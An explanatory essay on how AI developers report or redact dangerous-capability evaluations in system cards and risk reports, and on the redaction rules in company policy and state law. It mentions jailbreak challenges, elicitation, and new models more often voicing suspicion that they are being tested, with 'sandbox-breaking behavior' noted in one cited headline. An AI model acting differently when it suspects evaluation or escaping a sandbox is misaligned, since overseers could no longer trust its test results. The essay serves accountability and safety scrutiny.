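# Redacted reporting of dangerous capabilities in AI system cards, and how far it can be believed

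## What does a system card say about dangerous capabilities, and what can be missing?

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the results of the model's safety tests. It is also called a model card, model report or safety card. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) use part of their cards to report on dangerous capabilities, meaning whether the model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

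Developers leave some of what they learn about dangerous capabilities out of their system cards. They cut passages, omit scores, or describe a finding without giving the numbers behind it. Some critics suspect that developers do this to play down risks, while others suspect that they do it to protect claims of danger that the data would not support. To test either suspicion, an outsider has to know what a complete account would contain and which parts are missing.

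*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a record of one to two pages accompany any released model, mainly so that users could see whether it worked equally well for different groups of people. The paper already accepted that developers might withhold private information and proprietary training methods. The practice spread, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, a newer kind of document that developed alongside the card, runs to 104 pages.

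### Who writes these documents, and for what decision

The developer writes the system card and normally publishes it on the day of release. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI said that details of safety testing for its model Astra would come in the system card at launch. Cards follow a fairly regular layout. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers, in order, training data, useful abilities in medicine and genomics, what OpenAI calls preparedness evaluations (tests for severe harms, eight of them in biology and chemistry), and safeguards. Each card reflects a decision about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

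A risk report is broader and assesses how much catastrophic risk the developer's models pose together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for such risks, calls for one every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out. Each report covers the publicly deployed models, some that only staff can use, and the state of the company's defences. Anthropic's own specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether development and deployment should go on as planned. In both documents, therefore, the developer is judging its own product. Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does, but they start work after the developer has chosen how to present the case.

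### From threat model to safeguards

The argument about a dangerous capability usually follows the same steps, and Anthropic's February report includes nearly all of them for biological and chemical weapons.

A system card's account of dangerous capabilities begins with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm and where an AI system would help them. Anthropic treats two cases separately. In one, individuals or small groups with modest means try to get a known weapon. In the other, a better-funded team with expert support tries to create a new one. Each case has a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's current wording, a model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy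 a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons.

The card then describes the tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations. Some are sets of questions with fixed answers. Others are long tasks that the model does with tools, or open-ended sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from it (red teaming). The most direct kind measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they had before. In Anthropic's trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

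A score means little without a baseline, the result of humans or of an earlier model on the same test. The internet-only group in the uplift trial scored 25%. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times, against a threshold of 2.8. These are the results that Anthropic printed in February 2026 for models under its stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, and for those under its basic ones, ASL-2:

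| Test | Baseline or threshold | Models under ASL-3 | Models under ASL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Control group 25%; threshold 2.8× | 63% ± 13%, or 2.53× (Opus 4) | 42% ± 11%, or 1.70× (Sonnet 4) |
| Expert red teaming | None stated | Words only (Opus 4) | Words only (Sonnet 4) |
| Two long virology tasks | Threshold 0.8 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) and 0.635 (Sonnet 4) |
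| Virology questions with images | Human experts 22.1% | 0.483 (Opus 4.6) | 0.397 (Sonnet 3.7) |
| Four LAB-Bench tasks (biology research skills) | Human baseline, no figure | Above it on all four | Near it on three, well below on one |

Capability test results can prove less than they seem to. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. Musheno compares two findings. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the work. Anthropic acknowledges similar limits in its own tests.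 It has to use stand-ins for the dangerous task, it does not know how skilled a real attacker would be, and experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. They can write better prompts, supply tools, allow more attempts or remove the model's training to refuse. Both virology scores in the table are based on five attempts and would probably be lower with only one. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation techniques used. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a low score means the model lacked the ability, the testers put too little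 effort into elicitation, or the model refused to answer.

Tests can also become saturated, with models scoring so high that the results no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. On the virology questions with images, comparison with human experts no longer makes that distinction, because even the models under basic protections beat the experts. Anthropic says it now reports the score only to track the trend. When a test is saturated, developers rely on comparison with earlier models. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how Anthropic in July 2026 treated its new model as past every threshold that earlier models had passed, and as short of those that Mythos, a roughly equal model, had not reached. He finds this reasonable, but objects that the autonomy tests are fully saturated and that the company is "going on vibes" there.

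The last steps are the conclusion and the safeguards, and both require judgment. Opus 4's measured uplift was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic still decided that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, vetting of exempt users and tighter security around the model. It has since required them for every model of similar or greater general ability. It rated the remaining risk as very low but not negligible only after taking these protections into account. OpenAI uses named levels, including High and Critical. It announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, and that decision activated the matching safeguards.

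### Five forms of withholding

A developer can break this chain at any step, sometimes for good reason. An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm, such as a test question that contains a working method. An attention hazard is a statement that could draw attackers' attention to a promising route, even if it teaches them nothing. For example, reporting which stage of a weapons project a model helps with most could do this without giving any instructions. Developers also cite the law, trade secrets and privacy. Whatever the motive, readers first need to know what form the withholding takes.

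A marked redaction is a removal that the document shows. The contents list of Anthropic's February report includes the line "[Appendix redacted]", and a footnote gives public safety as the reason. The reader learns that an appendix exists but not what it covers. Another footnote, to the rule that two employees must approve access to a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), marks the removal of some content there, also for public safety. That mark is more useful because the surrounding text shows the topic. A developer can also disclose an omission in an ordinary sentence. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced serious flaws the model had found in a mobile operating system and a database, it did not name the products and explained that repairs were under way.

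Sometimes the developer names the test but leaves out the score, as in the LAB-Bench row of the table. Anthropic identifies the four tasks and reports that Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all of them, but gives neither the model's scores nor the humans', so readers can't tell how large the margin was. A missing score isn't necessarily secret, since Anthropic's risk reports draw heavily on its system cards and a figure left out of one document may appear in another.

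A qualitative summary gives the result only in words. Anthropic reports that expert red teaming on Opus 4 found substantially increased risk in "certain parts" of the path to a biological weapon, along with critical errors that would stop many actors from succeeding. The reader cannot know which parts these were, how many experts agreed, or how many actors count as many. Leaving the parts unnamed may well be right, given the attention hazard, but it is harder to see how publishing the number of experts who agreed would be dangerous. Some of this evidence was never numerical, so a summary in words does not always mean that someone removed a figure.

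If a report omits something without saying so, readers cannot tell from the text. An example from August 2026 concerns misalignment (the risk that models act against their makers' intentions) rather than weapons. Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 check the misalignment section of its new risk report against internal messages, confidential documents and source code. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*, the review found the section honest and broadly faithful, but also found that it did not mention repeated failures of a mechanism for excluding certain data, which it cites as reassurance. The Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) adds that the most informative incident was missing, and that Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. The August edition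 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the review its own section, without which outside readers would have had no reason to ask about the omissions.

Most silent omissions are more mundane than this. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers often leave out basic details of their methods, or change a published test without documenting the change well. Their example is OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, into an open-ended one. OpenAI mentioned the change and said it made the test harder and more realistic. But outsiders need the details of the new version to know what a score on it means and whether they can compare it with anyone else's.

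The fifth form is the test that a developer runs and never reports. This is the hardest form to document, and the evidence is indirect. McCaslin and colleagues point to general benchmarks, the ordinary tests of skill on which companies compete, where some developers have tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. They say only that the same problem might arise with safety tests in future. A developer can, however, say which tests it did not run. Anthropic states that it did not repeat the uplift trial on Opus 4.6, because it reserves this expensive trial for weaker models whose safeguard level is still in doubt. Without that statement, a reader could not have known whether the trial never took place or had produced an unwelcome result.

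### Why the mark matters

When a system card marks where text was removed, readers can ask what kind of material it was, whether the stated reason is plausible, and whether restoring the passage would change the conclusion. An independent party who has seen the full text can answer publicly without revealing it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give hazardous details to a third party and print that party's statement, or attestation, in the report. These checks are impossible when nobody outside the developer knows that something was removed.

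Anthropic now promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version of a risk report and to try to give a brief reason for each. The promise covers only what the company removes from the full report before publication, so it doesn't apply to information that the full report never included. The data-exclusion failures seem to have been left out of the full report itself, so marking every redaction would not have revealed them.

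Even an attentive reader can't always tell whether something has been left out. In the February report, Anthropic refers to an "Appendix 7.12" on the security of model weights, but the published appendices end at 7.9, and that subject is in 7.8. The number is most likely left over from an earlier draft. Appendices may also have been left out without any notice, and the report doesn't show which explanation is right.

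A report can also omit a fact because the developer does not know it, and outside readers cannot tell this from deliberate withholding. When Anthropic published that report, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for months on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, and the company had not yet found out. Clubic reports that the lapse lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges, and that Anthropic afterwards raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible.

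A developer or reviewer can easily remove some of this doubt by stating when nothing has been redacted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, open *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with such a statement. They explain that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions. Without this statement, readers would have had to guess how much of the review Anthropic had let through.

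## Why do developers withhold details, and what do the rules allow?

Developers withhold some of their safety evidence. The most serious reason is to prevent misuse, since a full account of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, meet legal and contractual duties, protect the privacy of people who took part in their tests, and keep test questions out of the training data of later models. Each reason applies only to some details. For example, a developer may withhold a training method because it would be valuable to a competitor, even if it would be useless to a terrorist, and may withhold a harmless test question so that later models aren't trained on it.

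### The case for withholding

Government testers, who have no model to sell, accept much of the case for withholding details. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guide *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by an international network of public AI institutes, makes transparency the default but allows exceptions for certain material.

One exception is test data with dangerous content. To find out whether a model can explain a dangerous procedure, testers often need a correct explanation to grade its answers against, and that answer key is in effect a set of checked instructions. Under the guide, developers can instead describe how the testers built and validated the dataset, perhaps with some invented examples.

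Developers also have reason to withhold what testers learn by attacking a model's safeguards. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Publishing a list of the jailbreaks that worked would show attackers how to get past the safeguards. The developer needs the same list to repair the model, so under the guide, testers send it securely to the developer or to a government institute.

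The guide also lets evaluators withhold test questions that are harmless. Once published, the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well because they have seen the answers, a problem testers call contamination. Developers could also train on imitations of the published questions, and the guide concludes that evaluators must hold back a large proportion of a test to reduce the problem much. Withholding questions helps readers, who can learn little from a score on a leaked test, but contamination does not justify withholding the score.

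Developers have a strong case for caution about misuse, because wrongly publishing a detail is harder to correct than wrongly withholding one. A company that leaves out the number of people in a trial makes the result harder to check, but it can publish the number a month later. Once it has published a working route around a safeguard, or the step of a weapons project where its model helped most, it cannot take the information back. The possible harm is also extreme. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

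A developer also can't be sure which detail will matter. An attacker can combine a hint from a system card with published research, hints from other companies' cards, and help from an AI model, possibly a better one than the card describes. For this reason, the Canadian guide tells evaluators to consider what someone could infer from the information they share, as well as what it states. Most people couldn't evaluate the hazardous details anyway, because few can tell whether a laboratory protocol is sound. A developer can show the material privately to some who can.

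### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models, has tried to turn this caution into a rule about who receives which information. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, issued in March 2025, sorts the information from a biological safety test by audience. The Forum describes the document as its member firms' preliminary thinking after discussions with experts. Under its precautionary principle, a developer shares information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so creates no information or attention hazard.

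| Tier | Who sees it | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results of public benchmarks; participants' background; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; model enhancements\* |
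| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies or others who need the information | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

The asterisks mark items that may move to another tier depending on the result of the test.

The public tier includes a fair amount of detail. The Forum wants developers to state how accurate their models were, even on private tests, and to give one example question from each benchmark with any hazardous part removed. If people took part in a test, the report should describe their expertise and give the human baseline, which the Forum thinks would probably not add to the risk. Reported limitations should include weak statistical power, meaning too few participants or questions to detect a real difference. The Forum also asks for full results on public benchmarks. LAB-Bench is a public benchmark, so under the Forum's scheme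 the LAB-Bench scores missing from Anthropic's February risk report should be public.

The second tier holds much of what a specialist would need to judge a test. The Forum would put the detailed design of uplift studies there or keep it private altogether. It also puts elicitation techniques, which it calls "model enhancements", in this tier because they could help an attacker get more capability out of the model.

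Many of the Forum's experts wanted elicitation details in the public tier, but the group could not reach a consensus. One proposal, in a footnote, is that developers might publish the hours spent on elicitation or the general approach. The STREAM standard, by contrast, calls for elicitation techniques in the report itself.

In the third tier, the Forum treats secrecy about a vulnerability as temporary. A developer may share the details more widely once it has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as twelve months. Training data stays private permanently because of misuse, commercial and attention-hazard concerns, but a developer may announce that it has excluded some kind of data, such as virology.

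Some of the experts whom the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, however, researchers may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish little beyond the overall risk level. This makes sense because a record of a model's failures helps an attacker less than a record of its successes. But it leaves readers with the least evidence when the claim is most alarming, and a company that exaggerated its model's abilities could cite the same guidance to justify withholding evidence.

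A developer can also reveal information by letting test results determine what it publishes. Suppose it names the field of biology in which it tested each weak model, then stops doing so for a strong one. An attentive attacker would learn something from the change. The developer could prevent this by deciding before the test what it will publish whatever the outcome, which would also stop it from publishing only the flattering results. But it would have to write the rule for the worst case, and so withhold some details about weak models that it could safely have published.

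### What Anthropic's policy permits

The Forum's tiers are advice. Anthropic sets out its own rules for risk reports in section 3.5 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. The policy has included a section on publication and redactions since *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February.

The company undertakes to try to minimise redactions, both in the public version and in the version for ordinary staff. It then lists four grounds for making them:

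- **Legal compliance**, which includes export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties.
- **Intellectual property**, which includes technical details of models and training, trade secrets and "other confidential business information".
- **Public safety**, for information that someone could exploit to cause harm.
- **Privacy**, for the protection of individuals.

These grounds are broad, and Anthropic introduces the list with the words "include but are not limited to", so a reason not on the list can still justify a removal. Anthropic also has some control over the contract ground. When it hires a firm to run a test, they negotiate what each may disclose, so Anthropic has agreed to any confidentiality clause that binds it. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic gives its training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of the sensitive details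 it expects to protect, and neither mainly concerns weapons.

Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction but only aims to justify it, and warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". A footnote reading "removed for public safety" would fully satisfy the policy. Marking a redaction without giving a reason might also satisfy it, if the company had tried to justify the redaction and found that it could say nothing.

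Anthropic promises to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with the rest of its regular-clearance staff. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, receive the approved report, as do outside reviewers in some cases. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Many people could therefore notice if a redaction hid an embarrassing fact, but all of them would work for the company or have some formal relationship with it.

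The current policy improves on Anthropic's earlier practice. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections the company switched on in May 2025, opens with a single notice covering everything that was removed. According to this notice, the internal version has more detail on proprietary information, on information that could help attackers, and on "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". Readers learn what kinds of material were removed, but not where each cut was made or the reason for it.

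Preliminary analyses are an odd item to list with trade secrets and attack methods, because being preliminary does not make a result dangerous or commercially valuable. A company has good reason not to publish unfinished work, since it may be wrong and others may quote it as settled, but an early result is sometimes the first warning of a problem.

Anthropic also did not withhold all of its preliminary results. The appendices to the same report include preliminary results from an uplift trial with a recently discovered jailbreak. In the main text, Anthropic cites an internal uplift study of one jailbreak strategy, apparently the same trial, as further evidence that even a successful jailbreak may make the model much less capable. That finding supports Anthropic's case, but readers cannot tell whether the withheld preliminary analyses did too. The current policy does not include preliminary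 status among its four grounds for withholding material, though its open wording would allow Anthropic to use that ground again.

### What the law permits

Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the new version. State law is harder to change, and in one respect it is stricter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a transparency report, which can take the form of a system card, when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

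The law allows a developer to redact what it publishes when this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

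Unlike section 3.5, California's law has a closed list of grounds for redaction and requires each redaction to be necessary. The list has no general category for confidential business information or preliminary analyses. A private contract is not a federal or state law, so on the face of the text a confidentiality clause would not justify a redaction unless the content also fell under another ground, such as trade secrets. The duty to explain is also firmer, since the developer must say what kind of material it removed and why. The two sets of rules can coexist because the statute covers only what a developer publishes to comply with it, and a risk report may contain much more. Anthropic says in its policy that it handles the specific requirements of such laws in separate documents.

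The main weakness of the California law is that it calls for "summaries", which can leave out details without redacting them. If a developer writes that experts found its model to be of limited help with biological weapons, but omits the number of experts and their scores, it has summarised an assessment and redacted nothing. It therefore has no redaction to describe, and the five-year rule for unredacted information does not obviously apply to the scores. The developer would have more duties if it published a detailed table with two cells blacked out than if it published no table.

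The law partly limits what developers can withhold by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that left out a decisive bad result might well be misleading. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. To show that a summary didn't qualify for this exemption, someone would first have to find out what it had left out.

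The redaction clause gives no one the right to see the full version. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of a different kind of assessment, which covers the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Employees may be best placed to challenge a redaction. The law protects certain staff who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

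The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaces the text of the state's RAISE Act. Its redaction clause repeats California's almost word for word, with the same grounds for redaction, the same required description and the same five-year period. Like California's law, it requires only summaries. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will then run the scheme. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report, which must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

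The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed went further. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it would have let the Attorney General obtain a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, and it would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The legislature repealed that text. If it had survived, a public official with no stake in the company could have compared the redacted and unredacted protocols, and an investigator could have rerun a test whose published result looked doubtful.

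The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. They have to publish only a summary, and only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove material from it to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information.

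According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315, broadly tracks the California and New York laws but is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Auditors must get unredacted versions of the material that developers publish, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

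This will be the first time that United States law requires developers to show an outsider the full text. However, the auditor checks only whether the company did what the Act and its own framework require, and a company can follow its procedures exactly and still misjudge how dangerous its model is. An auditor could reasonably ask whether a particular redaction was necessary, because the developer must also comply with the limits on redaction. Whether auditors will do so depends on standards that the profession has yet to develop.

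Developers may also redact the audit reports. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body, including the emergency management agency that administers the Act, has an explicit right to the unredacted reports. The developer must keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that.

| Rule | Permitted grounds | Duty to explain | Who sees the full text |
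|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy 3.4 (voluntary) | Law and contracts; intellectual property; public safety; privacy; other grounds possible | Must disclose each redaction; aims to justify it briefly | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 staff; outside reviewers in some cases |
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets; cybersecurity; public safety; national security; federal or state law | Must describe character and justification, as far as the concern permits | The redaction clause names nobody; developer keeps it for five years |
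| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Broadly as in California and New York | Broadly as in California and New York | Independent auditor; no explicit right for any state body |

### Which details the reasons can justify

None of these rules specifies which items in a safety test are dangerous, but readers can identify some of them from developers' reasons for withholding details.

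The risk of misuse is a convincing reason to withhold the content of a hazardous task, its answer key, the text of a jailbreak that still works, or a full threat model that ranks the routes to a weapon. Each could save an attacker time. Misuse is a much weaker reason to withhold the size of a test or trial, because learning that a trial had 40 participants rather than 12 brings an attacker no closer to a weapon.

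Such numbers can change how a reader should interpret a result. The Canadian guide gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Because those questions are only a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, and a rival model that scored 87% might be no better. If the model scored 83% on 1,000 questions, the interval would shrink to roughly 81% to 85%, and the rival's lead would be more likely to reflect a real difference. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell these cases apart. The same problem arises when a developer says that a model stayed below a threshold, because a wide interval may mean that the test result doesn't support the claim.

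Anthropic's own practice suggests that it can publish such figures safely. Its May 2025 safeguards report described a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50 hours. The report also gave the average score of the successful jailbreaks on each question, alongside the pass mark and the score of a model without safeguards. Attacks on chemical weapons safeguards are about as sensitive as any subject in a system card, yet Anthropic published these figures while withholding the methods.

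The example has limits because the classifiers in the challenge were not the ones Anthropic went on to deploy. The same numbers for a live system could be more useful to an attacker, since a table of how often the current safeguards fail on each topic would show which topics are least protected. Some capability scores carry a similar risk, such as scores showing that a model is weak at every stage of a weapons project except one. The developer could then publish an overall score and withhold the breakdown. The sample size, baseline and confidence interval for the overall score would still be harmless.

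A developer can plausibly call the composition of its training data, or a costly test it built, a trade secret. It can hardly say the same of its model's score on someone else's public benchmark, or of the number of attempts the model had. Privacy justifies removing names from a red-teaming report but not the experts' fields or years of experience, unless the group is so small that these would identify someone. Contractual reasons are harder to assess from outside because readers do not know what the parties agreed.

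Removals are hardest to judge when both safety and commercial interests favor them. Elicitation techniques, for example, might help an attacker and would also be useful to a competitor. The Forum openly gives both kinds of reason for keeping training data secret, and its second tier groups tests that are too hazardous to release with tests that are merely proprietary. Both interests also favor withholding details of how model weights are secured, because a thief who stole the weights would harm the company and might then harm the public.

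A developer that has both motives can truthfully give either, and public safety attracts less criticism. California's requirement to describe the character of a redaction helps somewhat. A specialist who reads "Elicitation method, removed for public safety" can at least ask why the company could not have given the hours spent or the general approach, as the Forum suggests. The May 2025 notice covers a whole report with one sentence that cites proprietary information, help to attackers and unfinished work. A specialist reading a notice like that would not know that there was an elicitation method to ask about.

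## How do developers report biological, chemical and cyber results today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published new system cards in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos. A capability score for Mythos therefore also indicates what Fable could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

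For cyber, both companies report success rates on publicly known software flaws. For biology, they combine scores with experts' grades and written opinions. Few tests are specific to chemistry.

### Biology

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having teams use it to work on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders then scored the teams' reports. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the results from the system card. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports, up from 8.4 days for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare-earth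 group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

The 15 days are an estimate of the time the model saved, and the feasibility score is a rating of whether the plan would work. A model can save experts weeks of reading and calculation and still leave them with a plan that fails. The estimate is also a grader's opinion, whereas Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 measured uplift against a control group.

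Anthropic describes the weaknesses of Mythos 5.2 in words. The model cited literature that had little to do with the problem and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis but judges novelty poorly. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons.

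OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests by the decision they inform. Its contents list has separate headings for tests used to assess the High level, tests used to assess the Critical level, and "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results OpenAI treats as bearing directly on a threshold. The biology material runs from page 7 to page 22.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two new tests, which the company calls internal and exploratory. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet made them public, so the model could not have learned them from published papers, but 21 is a small number from which to judge a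 general ability. EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein will be. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy and grades its novelty separately, so a method must be both accurate and new to get full credit.

OpenAI reported little overall change in biology since GPT-6 Astra, its model from September. thezvi reads the card as showing a slight fall in scores on the High-level tests and a small net gain on the Critical-level tests. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. It also said it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold, and was developing four scenarios for closer analysis.

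A developer's choice of verb can show whether it is taking a precaution or claiming that a model has reached a capability threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to "treat" its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, explaining that it had no definitive evidence. Its November 2026 card says that its models "meet" the threshold.

Both developers also give readers a reason to be careful with low scores. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found its new models more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

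### Chemistry

Developers usually put chemistry and biology under one heading but test mostly biology. OpenAI's October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, a life-sciences model, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", and all eight appear from their names to be biological. They include virology troubleshooting, protein function prediction, and questions about biological risk. That focus is natural for a life-sciences model, but general-purpose models show the same pattern. None of the five rows in the results table that Anthropic published in February 2026 was specifically about chemistry.

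Chemistry appears more often in tests of safeguards. The eight questions in Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, for example, were about chemical weapons. Such a test measures whether attackers can get a model to answer, not how much the answers would help them beyond what they could find elsewhere.

The thresholds also combine biology and chemistry. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover both chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI has a single rating for the two fields. Readers cannot tell from a High rating in OpenAI's "Biological and Chemical capabilities" whether the model reached that level in biology, chemistry or both. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses a broader domain that also includes radiological and nuclear risks.

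Developers report much less about how much a model would help with a chemical weapon than about how much it would help with a virus. They might have good reasons to concentrate on biology, such as a belief that biological weapons could kill more people.

### Cyber

Cyber tests are easier to score than biological or chemical ones because an attack on a computer system either works or doesn't, so nobody has to grade a plan for feasibility. Developers can also test models on real flaws that software makers have already disclosed, so publishing a success rate doesn't reveal new flaws to attackers.

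OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on flaws made public between June and August 2026 in Google's Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 50.5% for Sol, the lighter model. Because these are percentages of attempts, a model that exploited half the flaws every time would score about the same as one that exploited every flaw half the time. The second would worry defenders more, because an attacker can try again.

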